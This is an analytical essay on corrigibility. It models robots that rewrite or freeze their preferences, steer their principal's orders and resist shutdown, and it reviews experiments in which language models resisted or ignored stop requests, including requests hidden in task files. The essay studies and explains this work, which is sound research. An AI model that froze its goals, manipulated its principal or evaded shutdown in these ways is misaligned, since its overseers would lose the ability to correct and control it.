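EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

The AI must then choose a policy that it could not improve under one reward function without making it worse under another. In the cake case, suppose doing nothing means no dinner and scores 0 on both days. Vegetables and cake then both pass, and the rule doesn't choose between them. If instead cake scores −10 by her Monday wishes and vegetables score −10 by her Tuesday wishes, neither dinner passes, nor does any coin toss between them, so the robot must serve nothing.

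The rule does better with the circular instructions. Suppose the principal cares only about what she ends up with, and would make the swaps herself if the robot did nothing. A warning that stopped her would leave her with an apple and 30 coins instead of an apple and 27. That is better by each day's ranking, so the warning is unambiguously desirable. The constrained real-time rule bans all influence on θ, which includes beliefs. It would forbid the warning because even a true warning changes her beliefs, although she would probably want to hear it.

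These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail in practice. Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows a person's possible reward functions and how they change. This makes the negative result stronger, since better information would not remove the difficulty. They remain cautiously optimistic because people manage, without a general theory, to help friends whose wants change.

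Carroll and colleagues' model also can't directly score a change from one cognitive state to another, since its reward functions score what happens under each state. This matters in the cake case because Monday's order is partly about such a change. The principal foresaw that she would want cake and asked the robot not to give in. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a model with explicit preferences about these changes might better capture when influence is legitimate. It would still need a rule for what happens when she changes those preferences too.

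More recent work focuses less on choosing one evaluation and more on how wants develop. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) treat alignment as governing an AI's influence on people's preferences over time. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, longer-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. The request for cake looks like a short-term want and Monday's order like a longer-term commitment, which gives the robot a reason to favour Monday's order regardless of which came first.

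But the robot would have to tell a craving from a considered decision to give up the diet, and the principal might ask for cake in the same words either way. Kanwal and Tran want people's values to develop in ways those people endorse on reflection. That helps if her Monday and Tuesday selves would agree after thinking it over. Otherwise, the robot must again decide which of them to believe.

Asking her can also affect the answer. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they heard its survival rate than when they heard its death rate, although the probabilities were the same. The robot could tell the principal with the apple that she has lost 3 coins, or that she still has 27 of her 30, and its choice of words might affect whether she orders another round.

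## An agent that can rewrite its own preferences

To turn a coherence argument into a forecast, one has to assume that an agent which can lose units will notice this and revise the preferences responsible. The hallway robot can test that assumption if we let it edit its own preferences. It is standing in the middle of the hallway under order R, with an even chance that order L will arrive before it sets off. It can do one of four things, none of which uses any units:

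- freeze its present order, so that it wants the right end for good
- adopt a fixed aim of carrying out whatever order is in force
- commit to the plan that looks best now
- stay as it is

The robot has to judge these options by its current ranking, since it has no other. We assume that it cannot reach the switch or influence the principal, and that a new order counts as given even if the robot no longer cares about it.

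| Robot | Freeze order R | Adopt the aim of obeying | Commit to its best plan | Stay as it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order-tracking, with foresight | 9 | 2.5 | 9 | 2.5 |
| Order-tracking, naive | 9 | 2.5 | 9 | 9 (by its own forecast) |
| Obedience-valuing | 4 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Compensated by Holtman's method | 5.5 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| With a gap between orders (given R / given L) | 9 / −1 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 6 | 9 / 6 |

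The order-tracking robot with foresight freezes order R or commits to going right. It would give up as much as 6.5 units to do either, the same as it would have given up to jam the switch. Adopting the aim of obeying would not help it, because it would still go left under order L. If order L had been in force when the robot gained the ability to edit itself, it would have frozen L instead, because the L ranking values going left for certain at 6 and leaving itself unchanged at only 2.5. An order that the principal gave for five minutes to test the switch could therefore become permanent.

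The naive robot sees no reason to rewrite its preferences because it wrongly expects to go right whatever happens. It stops deferring once it learns to predict its own behavior.

The obedience-valuing robot refuses the freeze, which would send it to the wrong end half the time, and would accept only if offered at least 3.5 units. The robot with Holtman's correction also refuses. The robot with the correction that Soares and colleagues analysed would score 9 whichever option it chose, and Hudson's transformed robot is also indifferent, so even the smallest reward would decide the choice for either of these two.

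Every robot in the table except the one with the gap satisfies all four axioms when it chooses, but one of them prefers to escape its principal and others do not. This difference comes from the value each robot now gives to a trip left under order L.

Thorstad suggests another reason some agents would refuse to freeze their preferences. In a variant of the setting for Thornley's shutdown theorem, a person can first tell the agent that they would like to shut it down. The agent should then think a catastrophe more likely than before. If it cares about respecting human preferences, it will also not be indifferent between evading the request and leaving it alone. Rewriting itself so that it no longer wants to obey is a way of evading orders, so such an agent would count that as a loss even if it ended up at the right end of the hallway.

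The order-tracking robot wastes 2 units when the principal flips the switch and flips it back, but it can avoid this waste without giving up its deference. Suppose the robot knows that both flips will come after it sets off. If it stays as it is, it ends with 7 units, and if it freezes order R, it ends with 9. It also ends with 9 if it adopts a fixed aim of finishing wherever the last order says, because it then ignores both flips. Freezing does better than obeying only when the robot expects to finish under an order that its present ranking opposes.

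### Three routes to coherence

Grace describes three ways incoherence might disappear. An agent may make itself more coherent, its makers or a selection process may do so, or more coherent agents may outcompete it.

Grace illustrates the first with an assistant that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with added morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for less than the original $5 membership offered. If the assistant simply wants its owner to have a gym, a better gym and more money, but weighs these inconsistently between comparisons, its desire for the owner to have more money gives it a reason to change its preferences.

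Grace accepts that an agent faces no obvious internal pressure to change its preferences if it values a red ball at fifteen blue ones on Tuesdays and ten on other days, because it isn't incoherent. The obedience-valuing robot's preferences have the same structure, but depend on orders instead of days. The order-tracking robot's preferences don't, because on Monday it doesn't accept the ranking it will have on Tuesday. This disagreement between its present and future rankings gives it a reason to reform itself, although neither ranking is incoherent.

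The order-tracking robot, though perfectly coherent under each order, has a much clearer motive to rewrite itself than an agent whose preferences are incoherent at a single moment. In a note, Grace questions whether the second kind of agent has any reason to reform, and leaves the question open. Suppose an agent considers an apple exactly as good as 1 coin and also exactly as good as 2 coins. It could swap one apple for 2 coins and then the 2 coins for two apples, and by its own ranking neither swap would make it better or worse off. So it implicitly rates one apple as highly as two. It could also make the swaps in reverse and lose an apple without minding. If we asked this agent whether it would be better off coherent, its preferences would support "yes" and "no" equally well. Grace guesses that such agents do often want to reform in practice, as people do when they notice a conflict in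 what they want. That guess is reasonable, but it rests on what people are like and not on the money pump.

The second route can apply to agents that are already coherent. Grace points out that if you wouldn't pay $13 for a red ball and your AI buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you together could have done better, and you have a reason to change the AI. An agent that follows orders rarely gives its makers this reason, because its valuations change when theirs do. Measured by the principal's wishes, an obedient robot averages 7.5 units and one frozen on R averages 4, so makers who could see the difference would keep the obedient one.

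Whether they can see the difference depends on how they train and test the robots. If they tested only on days when the order stayed at R, both robots would score 9. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* (2026) considers whether training favours agents that care only about the state of the world over agents that also care about how they act. It concedes that results are often easier to score than conduct. For example, a trading firm knows its profit every day but may wait years for a court to decide whether a trade was legal. To put a rough upper limit on the extra expense of training agents that care about conduct, the post suggests training an unconstrained agent and then training another to imitate it except where it breaks the rules. That takes two training runs instead of one, which is expensive but not prohibitive. The method doesn't help if the first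 agent is already capable enough to be dangerous.

In the third route, the result depends on what the agents compete for. A robot frozen on R uses 1 unit of energy per trip, while one that obeys uses 2.5 on average, so the frozen robot wins if the winner is the one with the most energy left. If principals choose which robot to hire, the obedient one wins. *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will doom us all* predicts that the outcome will depend on how far AI systems are ahead of people and how well people supervise them and their developers. It also argues that many customers will prefer constrained agents because an unconstrained agent could lose all their data.

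The post is more tentative about what happens once AI systems design their successors. Some people fear that these systems would remove any constraint that was not really part of what they wanted. The post compares two constraints in a person's life. People resent needing somebody's permission and would remove that constraint if they could, but they regard wanting to be kind to their partner as part of themselves and would keep it. For an order-tracking robot, the next order is much like the need for permission, while for an obedience-valuing robot it is more like the kindness. Designers would need to know which kind of robot their training had produced, and the post expresses doubt that watching behaviour would be enough to tell them in a very advanced system.

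Grace thinks all three routes push agents towards more forceful pursuit of goals. A company that goes through three chief executives with different plans wastes effort starting and cancelling projects, even if none of them tries to thwart the others. But Grace doesn't know how strong the push is. People still make inconsistent choices between gambles after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution, although well-designed machines have sometimes quickly managed what took people that long.

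### A committee that signs a contract

In the table, the robot with a gap between orders seems safe because it gains nothing by freezing. But John Wentworth, who posted the toy coherence theorem as johnswentworth, and David Lorell have argued that such an agent will complete its own preferences.

They treat the agent as a committee whose members each have complete preferences. The committee makes a change only if it helps some member and harms none. In the hallway, one member always prefers order R to order L, the other always prefers L to R, and each wants as many units as possible under its preferred order. Each member blocks any switch away from the order it prefers, so the committee has no preference between the two orders, however many units are at stake.

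But the members can make a deal before they know what they will face. In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth restates the argument for a shutdown button. The agent commits in advance to pressing the button in some cases and preventing a press in others. If it chooses the right probabilities, the overall chance of a press stays the same and the agent gets better results when the button isn't pressed.

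For a version with orders, suppose gravel is about to fall on one side of the hallway, with each side equally likely. Any trip to that side will then use 5 more units. The principal will order the robot to that side, because something there will need attention. The robot can use 1 unit to steer the principal into giving the other order.

| Where the gravel falls | Leave the principal alone | Steer the principal |
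|---|---|---|
| Right side | order R, 4 units | order L, 5 units |
| Left side | order L, 1 unit | order R, 8 units |

Once the gravel has fallen, one member of the committee will veto steering, because that member would lose its favourite order. Before the gravel falls, both members will sign a contract to steer whichever side it lands on. The chance of each order remains one half, but the robot gets 8 units instead of 4 when the order is R, and 5 instead of 1 when it is L. If the gravel had a 60% chance of falling on the right, the contract would require steering in two-thirds of the cases where it fell on the right and all the cases where it fell on the left. The odds of each order would again be unchanged.

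Under the contract, the robot behaves as though it preferred 5 units under L to 4 under R, and 8 under R to 1 under L. A robot that only maximized units would behave the same way. The gap no longer affects the robot's behavior here, and the principal never gets the robot where it is needed.

The argument doesn't depend on the agent containing separate parts, so it doesn't matter that members of a real committee could refuse to deal with each other. As Wentworth says in the discussion of Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), an agent with the same incomplete preferences but no inner committee would commit to the same plan.

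Thornley answers that the problem, as Wentworth and Lorell first presented it, arises only under a myopic decision rule, a point that came up again in the comments on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*. Under this rule, as Petersen describes it, the agent looks only one step ahead, treats what it has as the default, and moves only to something it prefers. Suppose a robot under order R with 8 units can switch to order L with 6, and from there to order R with 9. A myopic robot refuses the first switch because it doesn't prefer L, so it never gets the extra unit. This loss gives the robot a reason to want a contract, but looking two steps ahead would also have prevented the loss.

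The reply works for that case but not for the gravel example, where the robot can foresee everything that might happen and would still do better under both orders if it could bind itself. The same problem of managing the news arose for the robot with a gap, but more is at stake here. Thornley hoped that binding oneself would usually take more resources than it was worth, but this robot could give up almost 4 units for the contract and still come out ahead under either order.

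### Petersen's theorems

Petersen set out to show that an agent with gaps in its preferences need not pursue dominated strategies. The proofs use two standards. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it also never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain when its preferences allow but don't require it to do so.

The agent's preferences need not be transitive. They only have to avoid cycles that contain a strict preference, which rules out the fruit agent but permits gaps. Petersen adds a rule for choosing over time, called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each point the agent considers whole plans and sets aside any that is worse than another available plan. It also sets aside any plan it considers exactly as good as one it has set aside. It may then pick any remaining plan that was not worse than another remaining plan at an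 earlier stage.

When the stranger offers to move the robot from order R to order L and then back to R with less charge, the robot rules out at the start any plan to take both offers. It may refuse both or accept only the first. If the two trades would instead leave it with more charge, its rule excludes refusing both, which the Caprice Rule would have allowed.

Petersen proves that an agent following this rule is opportunistic under more than one way of planning. A naive chooser, which picks the best plan afresh at every step, is opportunistic if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent would do after it. This condition would fail if, for example, the principal gave order L only when they expected the robot to obey it. A sophisticated chooser, which works backwards from its later choices, is opportunistic even then. The result follows almost immediately for a resolute chooser,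 because it carries out the plan it chose at the start.

These theorems answer the claim that gaps in an agent's preferences necessarily cause the agent a loss, but they have limits that matter for a robot that takes orders. Petersen assumes that preferences stay the same, so the theorems cover a robot with a gap but not one whose preferences change with its orders. They also concern only losses to the agent. In the gravel case, the robot has four plans.

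| Plan | Gravel on the right | Gravel on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Never steer | R, 4 | L, 1 |
| Always steer | L, 5 | R, 8 |
| Steer only towards R | R, 4 | R, 8 |
| Steer only towards L | L, 5 | L, 1 |

Always steering is better than never steering, because it leaves the odds of each order unchanged and yields 4 more units under both. The last two plans change the odds of the orders, so the robot has no preference between them and any of the others. Dynamic Strong Maximality therefore excludes only never steering, the plan that leaves the principal alone. Thornley's neutral robot, which decides only after the gravel has fallen, would refuse to steer and so miss a gain available under either order. A designer who wants the robot to leave its principal alone in this case has to accept that it will sometimes pass up sure gains.

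### Whether repeated choices fill the gap

Petersen also considered whether a long series of choices might lead an agent with incomplete preferences to behave as if they were complete, which is called trammelling. Petersen argues that this doesn't happen if the agent knows every choice it may face. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule might stand the same distance from a bale of hay and a bucket of water and be unable to compare them. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it was still free to choose the water.

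Unforeseen options can fill some gaps in an agent's preferences. Suppose the robot gives up order R with 9 units for order L with 6, and then discovers that it could switch back and have 8 under R. It must stay with L, because it knows it could have had 9 under R, even though it has no preference between 6 under L and 8 under R. But Petersen proves that if all options are sorted into classes, so that the agent can compare any two in the same class and none from different classes, at least one option from each class stays open. With two orders, the robot could still choose freely between the best result it knows of under R and the best it knows of under L.

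Wentworth objected that this removes the problem only by definition. The agent may be free to go either way before it chooses, but if it then picks a plan and behaves from that point on as though its preferences were complete, the gap is gone after the first step. With a shutdown button, the agent might pick a plan that guarantees a press or one that prevents it, and either plan would work against its operators. Wentworth wants the gap to appear in the agent's revealed preferences, meaning those that its behaviour displays.

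Petersen answered that the freedom at the start matters because the neutrality in Thornley's proposal relies on it. Petersen agreed that this freedom alone doesn't make an agent safe and that Thornley's other conditions are also needed, but had not yet worked out how an agent that satisfied all the conditions together would behave.

Another commenter argued the point with the example of an agent that starts with an outcome A, can move to an incomparable outcome B, and can move from there to an improved version of A. Petersen's rule lets the agent end with B or the improved A, but not with A itself, so it must take the first step. If A and B are different orders, the robot has to get its order changed to gain a unit it can reach only through the other order. Petersen replied that neither of the two permitted results had become compulsory. That is true, but it doesn't help a principal who wanted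 the robot to keep its original order.

Petersen's theorems show that gaps in an agent's preferences need not leave it worse off by its own preferences. Wentworth's objection still stands against the claim that these gaps keep an agent from interfering with its orders.

### Whether a flawed robot would welcome repairs

Designers are unlikely to get any of these robots exactly right in practice, but the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that they may not have to. An agent generally prefers to build other agents that share its preferences, so any distortion in its version of what its overseer wants will persist. But in a passage that *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* quotes, Christiano says a corrigible agent prefers to build agents that share its overseer's preferences, even if it doesn't fully share them yet. He compares the result to a basin of attraction.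 A ball that lands anywhere in a basin rolls to the bottom, and an agent that starts out close enough to corrigible would help people bring it closer. Harms made a similar claim for agents whose only goal is corrigibility.

Whether an obedient robot will accept correction depends on the flaw. A robot that values obedience but thinks "left" means left as seen from the wrong end of the hallway will welcome correction, because it wants to do what the principal ordered. A robot that training has left valuing obedience to spoken orders but not to written ones may refuse. Suppose obeying a spoken order is worth 10 units to it. If the principal tells it aloud to accept a repair, it gains 10 units by accepting, but the repair will cause it to make trips left when ordered to in writing, and each trip is worth −4 by its current preferences. It will accept the repair if it expects two such trips and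 refuse if it expects three. If the principal makes the request in writing, the robot will ignore it.

Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, is more concerned with flaws that nobody notices. Gillen compares an AI's designers to shipbuilders who can test a cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive a storm at sea after ten years of wear. They will soon fix the leaks and the drag. After that, they can learn nothing more from testing on the lake, and the ship's safety depends on how well they understand waves, rust and salt. The storm corresponds to the AI's situation after it has helped with ten large research projects, improved its own design and thought hard about why it does what it does.

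Gillen gives examples from human psychology of flaws that might show up only then. A person may have a wish they never think about until it becomes achievable. Someone may behave well out of habits they would drop if they examined them, or seek the approval of an imagined mentor whose blind spots they gradually learn. Training is a poor remedy because it can remove the bad behaviour testers saw without removing its cause. The AI's goodwill doesn't help much either, since the AI is also guessing about how it will change.

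Several readers looked for a middle ground. One asked why an AI couldn't flag a problem once it was no longer speculative but before it had changed the AI's motives. Gillen agreed that this could happen, for example if the AI gradually came to know more than its overseer. But he expected many changes to be sudden, because a mind that notices a habit it doesn't endorse may drop it at once. The reader replied that people often take a long time to change their habits, and that those who lose their religion tend to do so in stages, with doubts that others can see. Gillen partly accepted the comparison, likening the designers to a pastor who tries to catch the doubts early. A pastor who answers each doubt as it comes up may only teach the doubter to keep quiet, and Gillen has a similar worry about training.

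Gillen concludes that this way of developing AI is almost certain to fail. He bases this estimate on imagining many designs that would pass every available test and then go wrong, and he acknowledges that this method can exaggerate the danger by rewarding inventiveness. The estimate is still better evidence than the basin metaphor, which gives no reason to think that flaws people can't see would be corrected.

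Gillen had by then persuaded Harms of much of this. In November 2025, Harms wrote that the image hides how brittle the process could be. A small change to an AI system's parameters could greatly change how corrigible it is. A nearly corrigible system might be able to become fully corrigible only through a completely different architecture, in which case being close would be of little use. Harms also now expects the signs of trouble to disappear before the underlying problem is fixed. An engineer can stop an engine from coughing without fixing it, and would normally discover this by driving the car, but nobody can safely test a very capable AI that way.

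Harms's withdrawal was only partial. An almost corrigible system might still notice that it was starting to scheme, leave a note for its developers and shut down, which would give them a better chance than a system that would never do so. Harms would rather companies didn't build very capable AI yet, but recommends corrigibility to those that are set on building it. Gillen agrees that corrigibility would be the right target for engineers who understood how such a mind worked, but thinks aiming for it now would hardly reduce the danger. Experiments could narrow the disagreement, at least for flaws that show up in tests, but when Robert Wiblin interviewed Harms in October 2025, almost nobody had tried to train a model on Harms's proposal or built a benchmark for it.

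## Trained agents and language models

Researchers have trained agents using two of the designs described so far, Hudson's transformed goal and Thornley's preference gap. They have tested the preference gap more, including whether it lasts outside the setting where the agent learned it. Most language models have had no such training, but experiments on them can show whether more capable models have more coherent preferences and whether they are worse at following commands.

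### Training a preference gap

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) trained simple agents to have no preference about how long they run. The agent moves around a grid collecting coins and has a fixed number of moves before it shuts down. One square holds a button that delays the shutdown, so the agent can choose a short run or a long one. In the main grid, the best coin within reach is worth 2 on a short run and 3 on a long one.

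An ordinary reward teaches the agent to press the button nearly every time. The researchers instead used Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), which pays less for a run length the more often the agent has already chosen it. The agent plays the same grid many times in a series, and on the i-th run a coin worth c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here N is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most the agent could collect on a run of that length, and λ is a number below 1.

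Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent always takes the best coin for the length it has chosen, so that c/m is 1. If its first run was long, a second long run earns 0.95 and a short one earns 1.05. After ten long runs in a row, another long run earns 0.59 and a short one earns 1.69. Alternating would earn the most, but the agent cannot see or remember its earlier runs, so its best policy is to choose each length with probability one half and then collect as much as that length allows.

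Two measures track this. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length,

−Σ p(l) × log₂ p(l)

where p(l) is the probability of length l. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time, 0.47 if it chooses one of them 90% of the time, and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, where "available" means available on a run of the length it chose. After training, DReST agents averaged 0.99 on Neutrality and 0.90 on Usefulness, while agents with ordinary rewards averaged 0.20 and 0.94.

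Dividing by m requires designers to know how much an agent could achieve in each length of time, which they often won't. Thornley and colleagues therefore tried training without the division, in a grid where one coin was always worth 1 and the value of the other varied. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for every value from 0.1 to 10. This training therefore tolerates much larger errors than the fixed bonus for the compensated robot, which had to be almost exactly right once interference was easy. But an agent can score 0.5 while choosing one length 89% of the time, so an agent with that score is neutral only in a loose sense.

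These agents learned each grid separately, so their results don't show whether the gap carries over to new grids. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. On the test grids, DReST agents trained with two standard algorithms scored 0.74 on Usefulness and 0.75 to 0.77 on Neutrality, while agents with ordinary rewards scored 0.64 to 0.67 on Usefulness and 0 on Neutrality. The ordinary agents had scored higher on Usefulness on the training grids, and Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorizing those grids.

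The Usefulness metric somewhat overstates how well DReST agents perform, because it ignores what an agent gives up by choosing a short run. Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written versions of the choice. With ordinary rewards, it took the more valuable coin in all 1,000 test prompts. With DReST, it took that coin in 436 and the best short-run coin in the other 564. Both versions scored 1.0 on Usefulness, but if the coins were worth 4 and 2, the ordinary version would average 4 and the DReST version about 2.9. Thorstad argues that technical fixes for the shutdown problem greatly reduce performance, and leaves open whether the extra safety is worth it. Thornley expects the loss to be small outside such grids, because an agent there can rarely determine with certainty how long it will run, but nobody has yet measured this on realistic work.

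### Whether the gap survives in new settings

In later experiments, Cullen and colleagues trained two larger language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 2,048 prompts in which each choice had a guaranteed result. On 500 prompts about new kinds of task, both models split their choices almost exactly evenly between short and long runs, and nearly always took the better option of the length they chose.

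The harder test used prompts where the result depended on chance. The model could leave the probability of an early shutdown alone or lower it. A neutral agent would never lower it, because doing so reduced the score for each run length, even though it raised the average score. Resisting shutdown had the same effects in Thornley's paperclip example.

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
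|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Share of prompts where influencing it was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

The training clearly carried over, but only partly. It also did more than make the models choose at random, since random choice would have moved both averages towards 50%. In an earlier test with the smaller Llama model, training cut the rate of influencing a human overseer from 91% to 47%. That result is less convincing, because a model that had only learned to choose at random would score about the same.

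Cullen and colleagues also tested the two larger models when influencing shutdown left the score for each run length unchanged, and when it raised the score for every run length. Qwen behaved much as the theory predicts, with almost no preference in the first case and a preference for influencing shutdown in the second. Llama still tended to avoid influencing shutdown, even in the second case. It may have learned a simpler rule, to leave shutdown alone, which would explain some of its improvement in the main test.

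These experiments show that training can produce a preference gap and that the gap affects choices unlike those in training. They do not show whether the gap would last through a long period of later ordinary training, in which rewards would again favour long runs. The trained gap is also between run lengths, and none of the experiments trains a gap between one order and another.

### Coherence in ordinary language models

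Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked about each pair several times and in both orders, then gave each outcome x an average utility μx and a spread σx. The probability of choosing x over y should then be

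Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

where Φ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1. If a single ranking with some random noise lies behind the answers, this formula should also predict answers that played no part in setting the utilities.

A utility function fitted to the models' choices predicted those choices better for models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge. A model that chose at random would have cyclic preferences in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the rate was below 1% in the largest models. More capable models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average value of its outcomes, weighted by probability, as expected utility theory requires.

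The evidence on completeness is weaker. The models had to answer "A" or "B", and Mazeika and colleagues took greater decisiveness as a sign of completeness. But an indifferent model and one with a preference gap could both split their answers evenly. A gap as wide as the one between the hallway robot's orders would have made the utilities fit the models' answers badly, so the good fit is some evidence against very wide gaps among these outcomes.

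Mazeika and colleagues also tried to measure deference by describing futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed and checking how the model ranked those futures. Larger models more often ranked a future lower when it reversed a stronger preference. This resembles the order-tracking robot with foresight, which would rather freeze its present order than adopt a different one. But the prompts described changes of preference, not instructions from a principal. A model that valued obedience might dislike an unexplained change to its values and still accept one that its principal had ordered. Mazeika and colleagues say the result does not indicate that present models actively resist such changes.

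The abstract of an earlier study, *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024), seems to suggest the opposite, reporting that preference instability increases with capability. The researchers showed GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 cards from the game Dominion, six at a time, and asked which of each pair the model would rather have. They then looked for cycles in its answers and asked the model whether it wanted to remove them. They worded this question six ways, half of which asked about keeping the cycle instead.

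GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo, so the two studies agree on this point. Lucassen and colleagues use "instability" to mean that a model would change its preferences if it examined them. GPT-4 chose to remove its cycles every time, and GPT-3.5-turbo did not. GPT-4's behavior is close to the first of Grace's routes to coherence, in which an agent reforms itself.

Lucassen and colleagues worry about such a model working on long tasks. To do them well, it has to notice when a plan is failing and reconsider the assumptions behind it. If it does this thoroughly enough, it may eventually reconsider its reasons for obeying. In another of their tests, the models began solving quadratic equations by a method that would not work. The closer GPT-4 was to changing methods, the more likely it was to say, if interrupted, that it should change. GPT-3.5-turbo showed no such pattern.

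The card test doesn't show that GPT-4 would revise a preference for something as an end in itself. A player values a card as a means of winning, so a cycle among cards is a mistake about how to win. GPT-4 was also trained on plenty of text that treats cyclic preferences as irrational. Lucassen and colleagues leave open whether more capable models are approaching preferences that are both stable and corrigible, or losing inconsistencies that corrigibility depends on.

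### How far the coherence goes

A low rate of cycles is a fairly weak test of whether a model has a single ranking. If a model has one ranking with random noise, and it chooses apples over pears 70% of the time and pears over quinces 80% of the time, it should choose apples over quinces at least 80% of the time. A rate of 60% would break this rule without creating a cycle. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) reports significant violations of the rule in every model and dataset tested, which no single ranking with independent noise can explain. Several rankings predict the answers better than one. Explaining the hallway robot's choices also takes more than one ranking of positions, but the result does not show that the models' rankings depend on instructions.

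*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) has a similarly mixed result. Transitivity scores ranged from 0.957 to a perfect 1.000, and most models' preferences were nearly complete. But the models violated a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which adding a third option should not change how strongly a model favours the first over the second. (This is a different condition from the independence axiom of expected utility theory.)

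Models are even less consistent about what other people want. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had six models judge how much a person would value various flights, apartments and hotels. The judgments were too inconsistent for a single utility function to summarize. An AI that acts on its principal's inferred wishes could therefore leave the principal worse off through a series of purchases like those of Grace's gym assistant, even if its own aim was perfectly consistent.

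A coherence argument also requires preferences that guide what an agent does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferences do this in seven newer models. The models' stated preferences were coherent; a ranking fitted to some of their choices predicted 94% of the others. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low. Other models judged the entries without being told which outcome was at stake.

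| Comparison | How often judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort against not urged | 76.8% |
| Called "world-class" against called "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models worked harder when urged to, so they had not been working as hard as they could. Their work also got worse when the outcome at stake was harmful, so the outcome had some effect on them. But their own preference rankings made no detectable difference. Mazeika and colleagues had found that the largest models gave their highest-utility answer to more than 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. Those questions only asked the models what they would choose, whereas Zhou and Ackerman asked them to do a job. If a model's stated preferences have so little influence on its work,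 inconsistency among them does it little harm, and it has little reason to protect them.

### Responses to shutdown requests

Thorstad examines what he considers the most comprehensive study of shutdown resistance, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026). They gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

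An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate of shutdown resistance to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 resisted 67% of the time when told to comply even if its task was unfinished, and 2% of the time when told that the instruction took priority over all others.

Much of this resistance seems to come from a conflict between two orders, one to finish the problems and one to stop. Thorstad cites a follow-up by Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) at Google DeepMind, in which resistance disappeared in three leading models once the researchers explained how to comply. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was meant to wipe them and install a more capable system, although an agent that valued its own survival should have resisted more. Grok 4's behaviour is harder to attribute to ambiguity, but it is one model on one kind of task.

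In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models in more varied settings. They used 50 tasks from each of two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and 50 recorded sessions in which real developers had worked with an AI. At ten points in each task or session, they inserted one of six requests to stop. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from a trusted operator. A model failed to comply if it postponed stopping, refused, or simply kept working. Across 63,000 trials, the failure rate was 0.8% on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% in the developer sessions.

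In earlier runs, the models could not check who had sent a request. Biyani and colleagues also hid unauthorized stop requests in files that the models read as part of their work. The right response to these requests was to keep working. The results for Terminal-Bench are below.

| Model | Did not stop, with signature check | Did not stop, without check | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
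| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Without the check, Fable 5 appeared much less obedient than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it always stopped when it could verify the sender. It also ignored nearly all of the hidden requests, while Gemini stopped for most of them. Much of the apparent resistance in the middle column may therefore be caution about who is giving the order. Qwen's results on Terminal-Bench also fit this explanation. Its failure rate fell from 21.6% for requests near the start of a task to 2.9% for those near the end, mostly because it called fewer requests suspicious.

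Other failures were misunderstandings. When a request to stop mentioned that Kimi had used 95% of its token budget (the amount of text it could process), Kimi sometimes treated this as a deadline and hurried to finish. In the developer sessions, models agreed to stop but selected the option to postpone in 18.5% of the failures whose reasons the researchers classified.

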